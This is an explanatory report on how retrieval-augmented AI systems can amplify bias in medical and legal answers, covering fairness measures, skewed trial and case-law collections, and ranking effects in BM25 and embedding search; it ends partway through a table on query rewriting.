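# Bias amplification through retrieved evidence in medical and legal question answering

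## Retrieval-augmented answering and the meaning of bias amplification

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by searching a document collection and having a language model write an answer from the documents found. The collection is called the corpus, the component that scores and ranks the documents is the retriever, and the language model is the generator. Developers use RAG mainly to reduce outdated answers and fluent but made-up ones from language models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, list medical question answering and legal drafting among RAG's uses.

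Bias amplification in a retrieval-augmented system means that skew grows between the corpus and the answer. The corpus may lean slightly towards one treatment or one reading of a statute. The top search results may lean further, and the written answer further still.

Many clinicians now get answers from AI tools. OpenEvidence, a US platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a JAMA study summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Three of the study's authors came from the company. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the clinician's own field, where a lopsided answer is presumably harder to spot. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, nearly 40% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care. Lawyers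 were also already using language models when Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models handle discrimination law in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*.

### From documents to an answer

Two examples can illustrate the steps. A patient with mildly raised blood pressure asks which drug to take first. An employee who has just resigned asks whether their former employer can enforce a noncompete clause.

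Before either question arrives, developers assemble the corpus and cut it into passages. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2025) used PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks and Wikipedia. The corpus in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) also included clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. A legal corpus would hold statutes, commentary and precedents, which are earlier decisions that courts and lawyers use in new cases. Cutting can already affect bias at this stage because it can separate related text. A guideline may recommend a drug in one paragraph and rule it out for pregnant patients three paragraphs later, and a court's reasoning may be pages away from the line that names the state. After the cut, the system selects or leaves out each of those passages separately.

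Software then indexes the passages by converting each one into a form that can be searched quickly, usually a vector (a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning) and sometimes an index of its words. The system converts the question in the same way, and the retriever scores the passages by how well they match it. The employee did not name a state, so nothing in the question directs the search towards the right state's cases.

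The system passes only the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, to the language model. Ji and colleagues used 15 passages by default, while *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* tested values from 1 to 64 and used 32 in its main analyses. A passage ranked below the top k has no influence on the answer, however good it is.

The system then combines the instructions, the retrieved passages and the question into a single prompt, which the generator uses to write its answer. The generator does not have to follow the passages. Ji and colleagues describe a test case about first-line treatment for mild hypertension in which the retriever found a current guideline excerpt that named ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood-pressure drug, but the model chose a less preferred beta-blocker.

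### Three kinds of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three faults in these systems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Unequal answer quality between groups is closest to the ordinary sense of discrimination. For example, a system might answer correctly more often for men than for women, or for white patients than for Black patients. Researchers usually test for this with demographic perturbation, which changes only the patient's race, sex, age or similar attribute in a question whose correct answer should stay the same. The cause may lie in the search. *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* reports that in its experiments, such changes frequently replaced clinically relevant documents with literature that matched the patient's demographics but had no clinical bearing on the case.

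One-sided evidence is a problem for disputed questions, such as a choice between two treatments that are each supported by respectable trials, or a point on which courts have split. An answer to such a question can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, study this as informational bias, which is distortion through the choice and emphasis of facts. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, point out that the more closely a generator follows its documents, the more likely it is to carry over their stance, meaning whether they support, oppose or are neutral on the claim in the question. An answer that accurately restates one-sided evidence can still score well on the usual RAG quality metrics.

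Missing evidence is a different problem, because there may be nothing to rebalance. When Ji and colleagues posed a question from an Asian non-binary person with chronic kidney disease who wanted transplant guidelines, the retriever returned a children's guideline from 2009. The same problem can arise in law when a state's courts have published few decisions on a point. Neither a ranking rule nor an instruction to the generator can supply a document that the corpus lacks. Systems also miss documents that do exist. Wong et al. (2025), in *Position*, warn that retrieval-based medical answers omit critical relevant sources. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether a document was missing from the corpus or the system left it out.

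### Differences that an answer should keep

Some differences in the answers a system gives to different groups are correct. ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus, so a system that recommends them to a pregnant patient as a first-line treatment, as it would to other patients, makes a dangerous mistake. California law voids nearly all clauses that stop former employees from competing, while Florida courts enforce reasonable ones, so whether an employee is bound by such a clause can depend on the state.

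Discrimination law can require treating groups differently. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The store may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but federal law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. They reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model that never distinguished between groups could get a perfect score on those 32.

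Demographic perturbation is a sound test only where a clinician or lawyer has good reason to think the attribute is irrelevant, and someone has to make that judgement for each question. Ji and colleagues concede that drug contraindications can justify different handling. They also concede that one of their remedies, a majority vote across versions of a question with different demographics, could hide clinically important distinctions.

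### Amplification, stage by stage

The idea of splitting a skew by its source comes from research on search engines. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, studied Twitter searches about US politics. They gave each tweet a score for its political leaning, averaged the scores of all tweets relevant to a query (the input bias), computed a second average that gives more weight to tweets near the top of the results (the output bias), and defined ranking bias as output bias minus input bias. RAG adds the generator, and so a further subtraction:

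Ranking-stage amplification = skew of the retrieved documents − skew of the corpus

Answer-stage amplification = skew of the answers − skew of the retrieved documents

Suppose that 60% of the documents in a corpus favour option A and the rest favour option B. The retriever returns five documents, four of which (80%) favour A. Asked the question 20 times, the system recommends A in 19 of its answers (95%). The retriever has added 20 percentage points and the generator 15, so the share of answers recommending A is 35 points higher than the share of documents in the corpus that favour it.

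A single question of this kind is weak evidence, because five documents drawn at random from a large corpus with that 60–40 split would include four or more for A about 34% of the time. Researchers therefore average over many questions. The order of the retrieved documents can also matter, as well as the share that favours each answer. If each document for A scores +1 and each document for B scores −1, the corpus has an input bias of 0.2. When four of the five retrieved documents favour A, the output bias defined by Kulshrestha and colleagues is 0.92 if the document for B is ranked fifth, but 0.09 if it is ranked first, which is below the input bias.

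The 15 points from the generator could arise without any preference for A. A recommendation usually has to pick one option, so a model that always sided with the majority of its documents would turn 80% into 100%, whichever option they favoured. An experimenter can check by reversing the evidence so that four documents support B. If 95% of the answers then recommend B, the model exaggerates majorities. If only 70% do, it also has some preference for A.

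Amplification can also be negative, meaning that a system reduces bias. In the Twitter data, the ranking system softened the opposing slant in results about the most popular Democratic candidate and strengthened it for the most popular Republican. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) found both effects in one pipeline, using questions about notable people in 48 fields and a corpus of 4,800 biographies, half of them of women. Women received 12.5% of the exposure in the top five results, where exposure is a group's share of the retrieved places, with higher places given more weight. They made up 13.4% of the sources that the generator cited. Ranking therefore lowered women's share by 37.5 percentage points from their 50% of the corpus, and the generator restored about one point. The study has a single author and used one small generator, with 80 runs for each ranking method, so it illustrates these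 effects better than it estimates their size.

To attribute a skew to either retrieval or generation, an experimenter has to measure the other stage or hold it constant. Lai and colleagues held retrieval constant by giving the generator exactly one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning news article for each of 1,907 questions. Healthcare studies rarely control retrieval this tightly. Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 evaluations of healthcare systems in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (August 2026) and found that only 47 assessed retrieval separately. In the other 110, a skewed answer could have come from retrieval, generation or both.

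### What to compare the skew with

Amplification measures a change, and a change is harmful only by comparison with some idea of the right level. There are several candidates.

The corpus share makes sense where the corpus is itself a fair sample. *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the target for a system that looks up similar past patients in hospital discharge summaries. Women account for 43% of patients in that dataset, so the target for records of women is 43% of the places. However, if the hospital saw too few patients from some group, the target preserves the shortfall. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) describes a research competition on fair search whose organisers tried to reduce this problem by setting the target halfway between a group's share of the relevant documents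 and its share of the world population.

The benchmark for answer quality is equality between groups, whatever the makeup of the corpus. African American patients make up 10% of the hospital dataset, but that does not justify a lower rate of correct answers for them. For disputed questions on which both sides have real support, Yang and colleagues measure distance from an even balance of stances, regardless of how many documents each side has in the corpus.

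Answers to a settled factual question should instead be judged against the best evidence. If large trials have established that A works better than B, favouring A in 95% of answers is closer to correct than favouring it in 60%, and the 40% of the corpus that favours B may be outdated. Treating A and B equally would then be an error. The same applies to a statute that has one clear meaning but much outdated commentary. A rise from 60% to 80% to 95% could therefore come from a system that exaggerates a dispute or from one that finds the correct answer in a messy corpus, and readers cannot tell which from the percentages alone.

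### Measures of fairness and stance

Several measures compare how often the system is right for different groups. Ji and colleagues compute demographic parity disparity as the largest gap in the rate of correct answers between any two groups g and g′:

DP disparity = max | P(correct, given group g) − P(correct, given group g′) |

If the system is right on 70% of questions about one group, 66% about another and 61% about a third, the disparity is 0.09. In most of the fairness literature, demographic parity concerns the rate of favourable decisions, such as loans granted, whether or not they are right. Ji and colleagues put correctness in the place of the favourable decision, so their figures are not comparable with figures from that literature. Equal opportunity disparity is the same gap over a narrower set, the questions that have a correct answer to find:

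EO disparity = max | P(correct, given answerable and group g) − P(correct, given answerable and group g′) |

Where every question is answerable, the two disparities coincide. Zero is ideal for both, and neither shows which group comes off worse.

Accuracy difference, which Lunardi and colleagues use, keeps the direction. They call the largest category of patients the non-protected group and pool everyone else as the protected group:

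AD = accuracy for the non-protected group − accuracy for the protected group

A positive value means that the protected group gets worse answers. The pooling makes the statistics more stable but can hide a small group with much worse results. The group disparity measure in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive value means that the protected group gets better answers. It also divides each group's exact matches by the total across all groups, so the result is the difference between the groups' shares of the correct answers.

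Retrieval overlap compares the documents that two versions of a question bring back. It divides the number of documents in both result lists by the number in at least one of them:

Retrieval overlap = | D₁ ∩ D₂ | ÷ | D₁ ∪ D₂ |

The overlap measure drops quickly. Two lists of five that differ in a single document share four of six distinct documents, an overlap of 67%. Two lists of 15 with 12 documents in common have the same overlap. A low overlap shows that the wording of the question changed which documents the search returned, but it doesn't measure whether the new documents were worse.

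Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) compares the exposure each group receives with a target. Each place in the list carries a weight, and a group's exposure is the weight of its places divided by the total weight:

AWRF = distance between the groups' exposure shares and their target shares

Lunardi and colleagues use a form of the measure in which 0 is ideal and the target is each group's share of the corpus. They weight all documents equally, arguing that a generator receives them all at once, though they admit that models sometimes miss things in long prompts. Studies of human searchers usually let the weight fall with rank, for example as 1/log(r + 1) at rank r, a choice that *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024) mentions. With that weighting, a group whose only document ranks fifth out of five gets 13% of the exposure, compared with 20% under equal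 weights. The TREC organisers also reversed the scale by subtracting the distance from 1, so that 1 is ideal, and *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) follows them. Anyone comparing scores has to check the direction of the scale first, then the target and the weights.

Retrieval can give groups unequal exposure without a large difference in accuracy. With five retrieved records, Lunardi and colleagues measured accuracy differences of no more than 0.01 in either direction for ethnicity, sex, religion and insurance, while AWRF ranged from 0.172 for ethnicity to 0.324 for sex. The generator in that experiment chose among four listed procedures, one of them always correct, and the prompt included the patient's own note, so an unrepresentative set of neighbours may have had little effect on its answers. Open-ended questions offer less protection because they don't list the correct answer.

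For disputed questions, the stance score of Yang and colleagues gives each answer +1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it opposes the claim, and then averages:

Stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all answers with a valid stance label

The score runs from −1 to +1. It excludes refusals, answers blocked by a content filter and answers the judging model fails to classify, because counting them as neutral would make a system look more balanced each time it declined to answer. With 100 supporting, 60 neutral and 40 opposing answers and 10 refusals, the score is 60 ÷ 200, or +0.30. In the earlier example, with A as the claim, the score rises from +0.2 in the corpus to +0.6 in the top five and +0.9 in the answers, so the increases of 20 and 15 percentage points become 0.4 and 0.3. Because the score describes a whole set of answers, a system that argued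 only for the claim on half the questions and only against it on the other half would score 0, as if it were perfectly balanced.

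## What medical and legal collections over-represent and leave out

Ranking-stage amplification is measured relative to the corpus, so it doesn't include any skew the corpus already has. If journals publish mostly the favourable trials of a drug, a retriever that samples those journals perfectly will still return mostly favourable trials, and its measured amplification will be zero. Medical and legal collections had skews like this long before anyone used AI to search them. Companies and researchers choose whom to enrol in a trial and whether to publish it, and many lawsuits end before a judge writes anything substantive. Researchers have measured several of these gaps in detail, but without testing AI systems, so the errors each gap would cause in an answer are mostly inferred.

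### Who takes part in clinical trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the demographic makeup of the trials behind the new drugs it approves. In *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, Zaaijer and Groen (2025) compared participants in the trials for drugs approved from 2017 to 2023 with the US population. They counted a group as adequately represented if its share of participants was not significantly below its share in the census. Only 20 of the 341 trials (6%) met that standard for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people at once. Among the drugs approved in 2023, 23% of trials adequately represented Black people and 30% adequately represented Hispanic people, compared with 81% for Asian people. Black representation had fallen since 2019 and Hispanic representation since 2017, although each trend rests on only a few yearly figures.

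The census is only a rough standard for comparison. A sickle cell drug trial would fail the test for having too few White participants, even though the disease mostly affects Black people in the US. Many of the trials also recruited abroad. In those run wholly in the US, Black participants averaged 17.7%, above their 13.7% share of the population, so much of the shortfall probably comes from where companies run their trials. The FDA's figures leave out American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders because too few take part for a meaningful comparison.

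A Black patient who asks how well a new drug works will therefore often get the average result of a trial with few Black participants. That average may well apply to them, but Zaaijer and Groen give one reason it sometimes might not, a variant of the gene CYP3A4. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down 30% to 50% of the drugs in clinical use. They report that 76.5% of people with African ancestry carry the variant, compared with 2.78% of people with European ancestry, and that people with two copies process some drugs more slowly. A mostly White trial would include too few carriers to show any difference. The system is likely to state the average with too much confidence, as if the trial had shown that it holds for everyone.

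According to *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies*, women averaged 51% of participants in the trials behind approvals from 2014 to 2019. But they made up only about 40% in trials of cancer drugs and of drugs for heart, blood, kidney and endocrine disorders, and 36% in trials of heart and metabolic drugs from 2008 to 2017. A woman who asks about a blood-pressure drug therefore relies on evidence mainly from men. How much this matters also depends on the size of the trial. A trial of 5,000 people that is 36% female still has 1,800 women, which is enough to estimate whether a common drug lowers their blood pressure but may be too few to detect a rare side effect.

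Clinical trials usually exclude pregnant patients. Pfizer and Moderna, for example, both excluded them from the main trials of their Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The warning against ACE inhibitors in pregnancy comes from case reports and observational studies, because nobody would now run a trial to test it. A corpus limited to randomised trials would therefore contain plenty of evidence that these drugs work and almost none that they can harm a fetus. A system using that corpus could easily give false reassurance by answering that trials have found no such harm, when no trial tested for it.

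Age limits and other entry rules exclude many older and sicker people from clinical trials. SPRINT, the large US trial behind lower blood-pressure targets, took only people aged 50 or over and excluded anyone who had diabetes, had had a stroke or lived in a nursing home. More than a quarter of its participants were 75 or older, so it provides evidence on old age, but much less on frailty. An abstract seldom lists every exclusion, so if the system retrieves only the abstract, the generator may have no information showing that an 85-year-old in a nursing home could not have joined the trial.

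### Trials that never reach the journals

A trial's result partly determines whether it enters the medical literature. To win approval for a drug, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, but it can choose which of them to write up for a journal. Researchers can therefore identify trials missing from journals by checking the FDA's files.

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA files to check 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* recounts that the FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and that all but one of those had appeared in journals. Companies had left 23 trials unpublished, nearly all of them with negative or doubtful results, and had presented some of the other disappointing trials as successes. Someone who read only the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials were positive, while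 the FDA had judged 51% positive. The benefits estimated from journal data were also too large. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that using the FDA's data instead lowered the estimate for every drug, by between 10% (fluoxetine) and 41% (nefazodone).

The problem has since become smaller. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). Six negative trials remained unpublished, and the other two appeared only in a combined article that led with a positive result. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the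 journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. This gap of 0.05 is half the gap for the older drugs. The study found no misreported trials for the two newest drugs.

The FDA reviewed seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone and judged two positive and five negative, but journals published reports of only the two positive trials. A system that searches published trial reports would therefore find two successes and no failures, however fairly it ranked them. Vilazodone's effect size is 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data, although the difference nearly disappears when the comparison includes only the doses that the FDA clearly approved. The missing trials may therefore matter less to a patient on the standard dose than their number suggests. The FDA's reviews are public, so a developer could add them to the corpus. Two review articles also mention the unpublished trials, and one calls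 the results "astonishingly unfavorable". Whether an answer includes the failures would then depend on whether the retriever returned a review or a report of a single trial.

Antidepressants are the best-studied case, and other drug classes may differ. Turner's group had earlier found weaker reporting bias for drugs used to treat schizophrenia and anxiety disorders. A system that answers questions about many drugs would therefore overstate the benefits of some more than others, which could distort its comparisons between them.

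### Country, language and outdated formulas

Rich countries produce a disproportionate share of medical research and guidelines, and most of the papers in PubMed are in English. This imbalance can affect diagnoses. American guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, while European guidelines use 140/90. If a corpus consists mainly of American textbooks and guidelines, the system may tell a patient in Berlin with a reading of 134/84 that they have hypertension, when their own doctor would not diagnose it.

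Guidelines from rich countries also assume equipment that many clinics lack. The World Health Organization's 2021 guideline on blood-pressure drugs suggests laboratory tests before treatment only when they will not delay it. An American guideline has less need for that exception, so a system relying on one might advise a rural clinic to postpone treatment until it had test results it could not get. A developer who collects only English documents also omits national guidelines in other languages, which may be the ones a patient's doctor is supposed to follow. Researchers have documented the concentration of evidence far better than the bad advice that might result from it.

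Old documents cause a different problem, because they remain in a collection after medicine has abandoned what they recommend. For example, doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function from a blood test. The 2009 version of the most widely used formula, CKD-EPI, multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys appear healthier. The 2021 version leaves race out. US patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated function falls to 20, and the multiplier would raise an estimate of 18 to 20.9, above that threshold.

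Twelve years of papers and textbooks contain the 2009 formula, and they match a question about kidney function as well as newer ones do. A system that retrieved one of them could tell a Black patient that it is too early to join the waiting list. The formula's effect on the estimate is easy to calculate, but how often a system would retrieve the formula depends on the corpus and on whether the system takes account of dates. Removing every document that mentions the old formula would be a poor solution because it would also remove the articles that explain why doctors dropped it.

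### Lawsuits that leave no opinion

Legal collections have a more basic gap, because most disputes leave nothing to collect. Many never reach a court, and US employers often require workers to take complaints to private arbitration, which produces no court opinion on who was right. Of the 407,379 civil cases that US federal district courts closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4. U.S. District Courts*. Another 60,674 ended without any action by the court. Many lawsuits settle privately. *Employment Discrimination Litigation in the Post Civil Rights United States* (2010) followed discrimination suits filed in federal court from 1988 to 2003 and found that a majority ended in a small settlement.

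Cases that produce an opinion also differ from those that don't. In *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), Siegelman and Donohue searched LEXIS, a commercial legal database, for the 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed from 1972 to 1986 in the federal district that includes Chicago. Only 867 (20.1%) had an opinion there. They then reviewed the court files for a random sample of 114 cases with an opinion and 105 without.

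| | Cases without an opinion | Cases with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in a settlement | 68% | 35% |
| Certified as a class action | 1.9% | 13.1% |
| Involved a claim of race discrimination | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| Involved a claim of age discrimination | 6.7% | 25.4% |
| Involved a dismissal from a job | 75.2% | 62.3% |
| Went to appeal | 1.9% | 20.1% |
| Average award per plaintiff, where known | $12,375 | $47,907 |

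The cases with opinions were larger and more complicated, and more of their plaintiffs were managers and professionals. Siegelman and Donohue attribute this partly to settlement. When both sides can predict the result, they save money by settling, so the cases left for a judge tend to be those with uncertain outcomes. The award figures are the least reliable in the table because they come from only 18 cases without an opinion and 15 with one.

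How much this selection matters depends on the question. An employee who asks what the law says needs opinions, because settlements do not state the law, but one who asks what is likely to happen to their claim needs information about all claims. A system that counted outcomes in the opinions would get an outright win rate of 54% for employers and a settlement rate of 35%. Employers won outright in only 28% of the cases without an opinion, and weighting the two samples by their share of all filings gives a settlement rate of about 61%. The system would make going to court look both riskier and more lucrative than it usually was.

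Coverage varies by district too. Siegelman and Donohue also sampled discrimination cases in seven federal districts and found opinions for 30.1% of those in Manhattan's district but only 5.5% of those in Atlanta's and New Orleans's. Across all types of civil case, Manhattan's district accounted for 22.4% of the closed cases in the seven districts but 38.5% of the opinions. These figures are decades old, and coverage was already improving in Chicago, where the share of cases with an opinion rose from 6% for those filed in 1974 to 27% for those filed in 1986. Today's opinion databases are probably more complete, but they still lack cases that ended without a written opinion.

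### Unpublished opinions and paid databases

When judges do write an opinion, they also decide whether it will count as precedent. Federal appeals courts marked 85.9% of their opinions and orders as unpublished in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts figures that exclude one specialised court. Unpublished opinions do not bind later courts, but despite the name, many are freely available online and lawyers may cite them. Siegelman and Donohue counted any opinion in LEXIS as published, so their figures are not comparable with these.

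A corpus of only published appeals court opinions would give New England more weight, and the West less, than their caseloads warrant. The share of opinions that judges leave unpublished ranges from 61.9% in the First Circuit, which is based in Boston, to 92.2% in the Ninth, which covers California and other western states. The Ninth Circuit produced 21% of all the opinions and orders in the count but only 12% of the published ones, while the First produced 2% of the total and 6% of the published ones. Including unpublished opinions would avoid that skew, but about six in seven documents in the corpus would not be binding. A system that doesn't track each document's status may present an unpublished opinion as settled law.

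Cost limits the collection further. Westlaw and LexisNexis, the fullest databases of US decisions, charge for access, and the federal courts' own system charges 10 cents a page for most filings. Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project has made nearly seven million American decisions free to use, but they come from the printed volumes of official reports, so most are decisions that courts chose to publish. Such a collection would serve the former employee with the noncompete clause badly if most similar disputes in their state ended with an unreported ruling from a trial judge, because the system might then answer from a few appeals or from another state's cases.

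Countries also differ in how many judgments they publish online for free. Ireland's Courts Service has published virtually all written Supreme Court judgments since 2001, and High Court judgments since 2005. Chinese courts put tens of millions of judgments online after 2013 but have added far fewer in recent years. A multinational corpus built from free sources would therefore contain more law from some countries than from others for reasons unrelated to how many disputes they have. If a question did not name a country, the system would be more likely to answer it under the law of a country that publishes freely.

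### What happens when a precedent becomes easier to find

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Ireland that tested whether making some precedents easier to find changes which ones judges use. Law teachers and students wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, at a time when Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases. The researchers paired decisions from the same year and area of law that courts had cited about equally often, then chose one from each pair at random. They put the articles on those 77 decisions online in 2019 and 2020 and kept the other 77 private.

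By the end of 2020, judges across all courts were citing the cases with public articles 23% more often, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Nearly all of the increase came from the High Court, where citations rose by a highly significant 66%, or about one extra High Court citation per case every eight months. Thompson and colleagues found no effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. They suggest that workload explains the difference, since the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments and the two higher courts had one for every 26, but the experiment did not vary workload.

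Because the researchers assigned the articles at random, the importance of the cases cannot explain the result. Access to the judgments cannot explain much of it either, since most were already free online. The articles made the cases easier to find with an ordinary web search and quicker to understand. They also seem to have influenced what judges wrote. Judgments that cited the cases with public articles moved closer to the wording of those articles, even when direct quotations were excluded, although some versions of this test were not statistically significant. Thompson and colleagues could not see the lawyers' written arguments, so they could not determine how much of the influence came through lawyers and how much through judges and their staff.

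The experiment involved people using a search engine, and it did not measure whether the extra citations made any judgment worse. It is relevant to AI because a small change in what was easy to find altered the work of trained professionals who had access to the full judgments. A RAG system may be more exposed to this effect because its generator receives only the top-k passages. A plain summary of a case is also likely to resemble an employee's question more closely than the judgment does, so in a corpus that holds both, cases that already have summaries would have an advantage in the ranking.

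## How search ranking selects a skewed set of sources

Retrievers score a passage by how well it matches the question, not by whether it is authoritative or balanced, so a plain summary of a case can outrank the judgment itself. Small, consistent patterns in these scores can therefore skew the results even when the corpus is balanced.

### Matching words

BM25, a keyword-scoring formula that dates from the 1990s, adds up a contribution from each question word that a passage contains:

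BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [ f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| ÷ L) ]

IDF(t) = ln[ 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) ÷ (n(t) + 0.5) ]

The sum runs over the words t in the question q. For each word, f(t, d) is the number of times it appears in passage d, |d| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the corpus, and n(t) is the number that contain the word. Developers choose the constants k₁ (often 1.2) and b (often 0.75). The constant k₁ is unrelated to the k in top-k.

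With those settings, one mention of a word in a passage of average length adds exactly the word's IDF to the passage's score. Two mentions add 1.38 times as much and ten add 1.96 times as much, with a ceiling of 2.2 times. A single mention adds 1.26 times the IDF in a passage half the average length, but only 0.71 times in one twice the average. BM25 therefore favours short and repetitive passages by design, which usually helps because such passages tend to be about the word.

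IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. This can distort the ranking when the rarest word in a question has little to do with the medicine. Suppose 50,000 of a million passages contain "hypertension" and 200 contain "Samoan", which gives the words weights of 3.0 and 8.5. If someone asks how to treat hypertension in a Samoan man, an average-length article about school meals that mentions "Samoan" once gets 8.5 points. A guideline can get at most 6.6 points for "hypertension", however often the word appears.

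Basic BM25 also ignores synonyms. When a patient types "high blood pressure", a passage that uses only the word "hypertension" gets no points, so the search tends to rank text written for patients above text written for doctors.

### Matching meaning

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, gets round the synonym problem by comparing the vectors of the question and each passage. Developers train the embedding model, which produces the vectors, to place texts with similar meanings close together, and the retriever typically scores each passage by cosine similarity:

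cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. After dividing by the vectors' lengths, the result depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, most with no identifiable meaning, but a two-entry example can show how a detail about the patient can change the ranking. The first entry represents clinical content and the second represents demographic content. Document A, a guideline on first-line drugs for hypertension, has the vector (1, 0). Document B, a survey of how common hypertension is in the patient's ethnic group, has the vector (0.5, 0.87).

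| Question | Vector | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drug should a patient with hypertension take first? | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same question with a demographic phrase added | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The survey now ranks above the guideline, although it doesn't cover treatment and the patient still needs the same drug. The order flips when the question vector is at about (0.87, 0.5), well before it reaches (0.6, 0.8) and while the question is still mainly clinical.

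The same movement would help if the added phrase were "who is pregnant" and document B covered drug safety in pregnancy. Cosine similarity can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only how close the texts are. Real embeddings don't divide neatly into two axes, so measuring how often such a phrase displaces useful documents requires experiments that vary patient demographics.

### Reranking and the cut

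Many systems search in two rounds. A fast method such as BM25 first picks out hundreds or thousands of candidates, and a slower, usually more accurate model then reranks them. The reranker can move a good passage from 300th place to first, but it can't recover one that the first round missed, such as a guideline whose terms didn't match a patient's everyday wording.

After the final ranking, the system passes only the top k passages to the generator. If k is 15 and the passages ranked 15th and 16th score 0.712 and 0.711, the generator receives the 15th in full but never sees the 16th. Differences this small roughly cancel out over many questions if they are random, but they add up if one kind of source consistently scores slightly higher.

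Suppose a search system scores 1,000 passages on a disputed treatment, 60% of them favourable. The scores on each side follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and favourable passages score 0.02 higher on average, perhaps because they are shorter. The two curves overlap so much that an unfavourable passage would often outscore a favourable one. Yet favourable passages would fill about 78% of the top 50 places and 83% of the top five. The skew grows as fewer passages are kept, because a small difference in averages matters most among the highest scores.

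### Short, early, repeated and literal text

Embedding retrievers consistently favor some documents for reasons unrelated to the quality of the evidence. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents from Wikipedia text that both contained the answer to a question but differed in one feature. In tests of 250 questions each, the retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the answer at the beginning, repeated the name in the question or spelled it the same way. For a question about "Seyhun", for example, a biography that used that spelling outscored the same biography under the name "Houshang Seyhoun". Shorter documents probably score higher because most of these retrievers encode a whole passage as one vector, so surrounding text dilutes the sentence with the answer.

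Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases. One document was short and repeated the name but lacked the answer, while the other contained the answer between eight sentences on an unrelated subject. Eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. When the researchers added a false answer to the short document, retrievers still ranked it higher every time, and a language model performed 34% worse when given that document than when given none.

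This test was deliberately adversarial, since few real passages place one useful sentence among eight irrelevant ones. Its questions were also simple, covering people, places and works. But medical and legal documents often have a milder form of the same pattern, because a guideline's exceptions and a court's ruling often come late in the text. A clinic's web page that opens with its conclusion in everyday language has the features these retrievers favour.

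### Rewriting the question before the search

Many RAG systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before searching, which might weaken these preferences. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) tested this on six retrievers and the same four biases, making 24 combinations. The simplest method rephrases the question. HyDE has the model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches with that passage instead. Query2Doc adds the passage to the original question.

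The study measured bias with a t-statistic, which divides the average score gap between paired documents by the uncertainty in that average. A value of zero means no consistent preference. The study also repeated the hostile test with combined biases on three of the retrievers. The last column gives the results for CoCoDR, the retriever that improved most.

| Method | Average size of t | Significant biases (of 24) | Correct document ranked higher, combined biases |
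|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.72 | 21 | 2.0% |
| Simple rewriting | 4.02 | 13 | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 | 20.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 | 18.0% |

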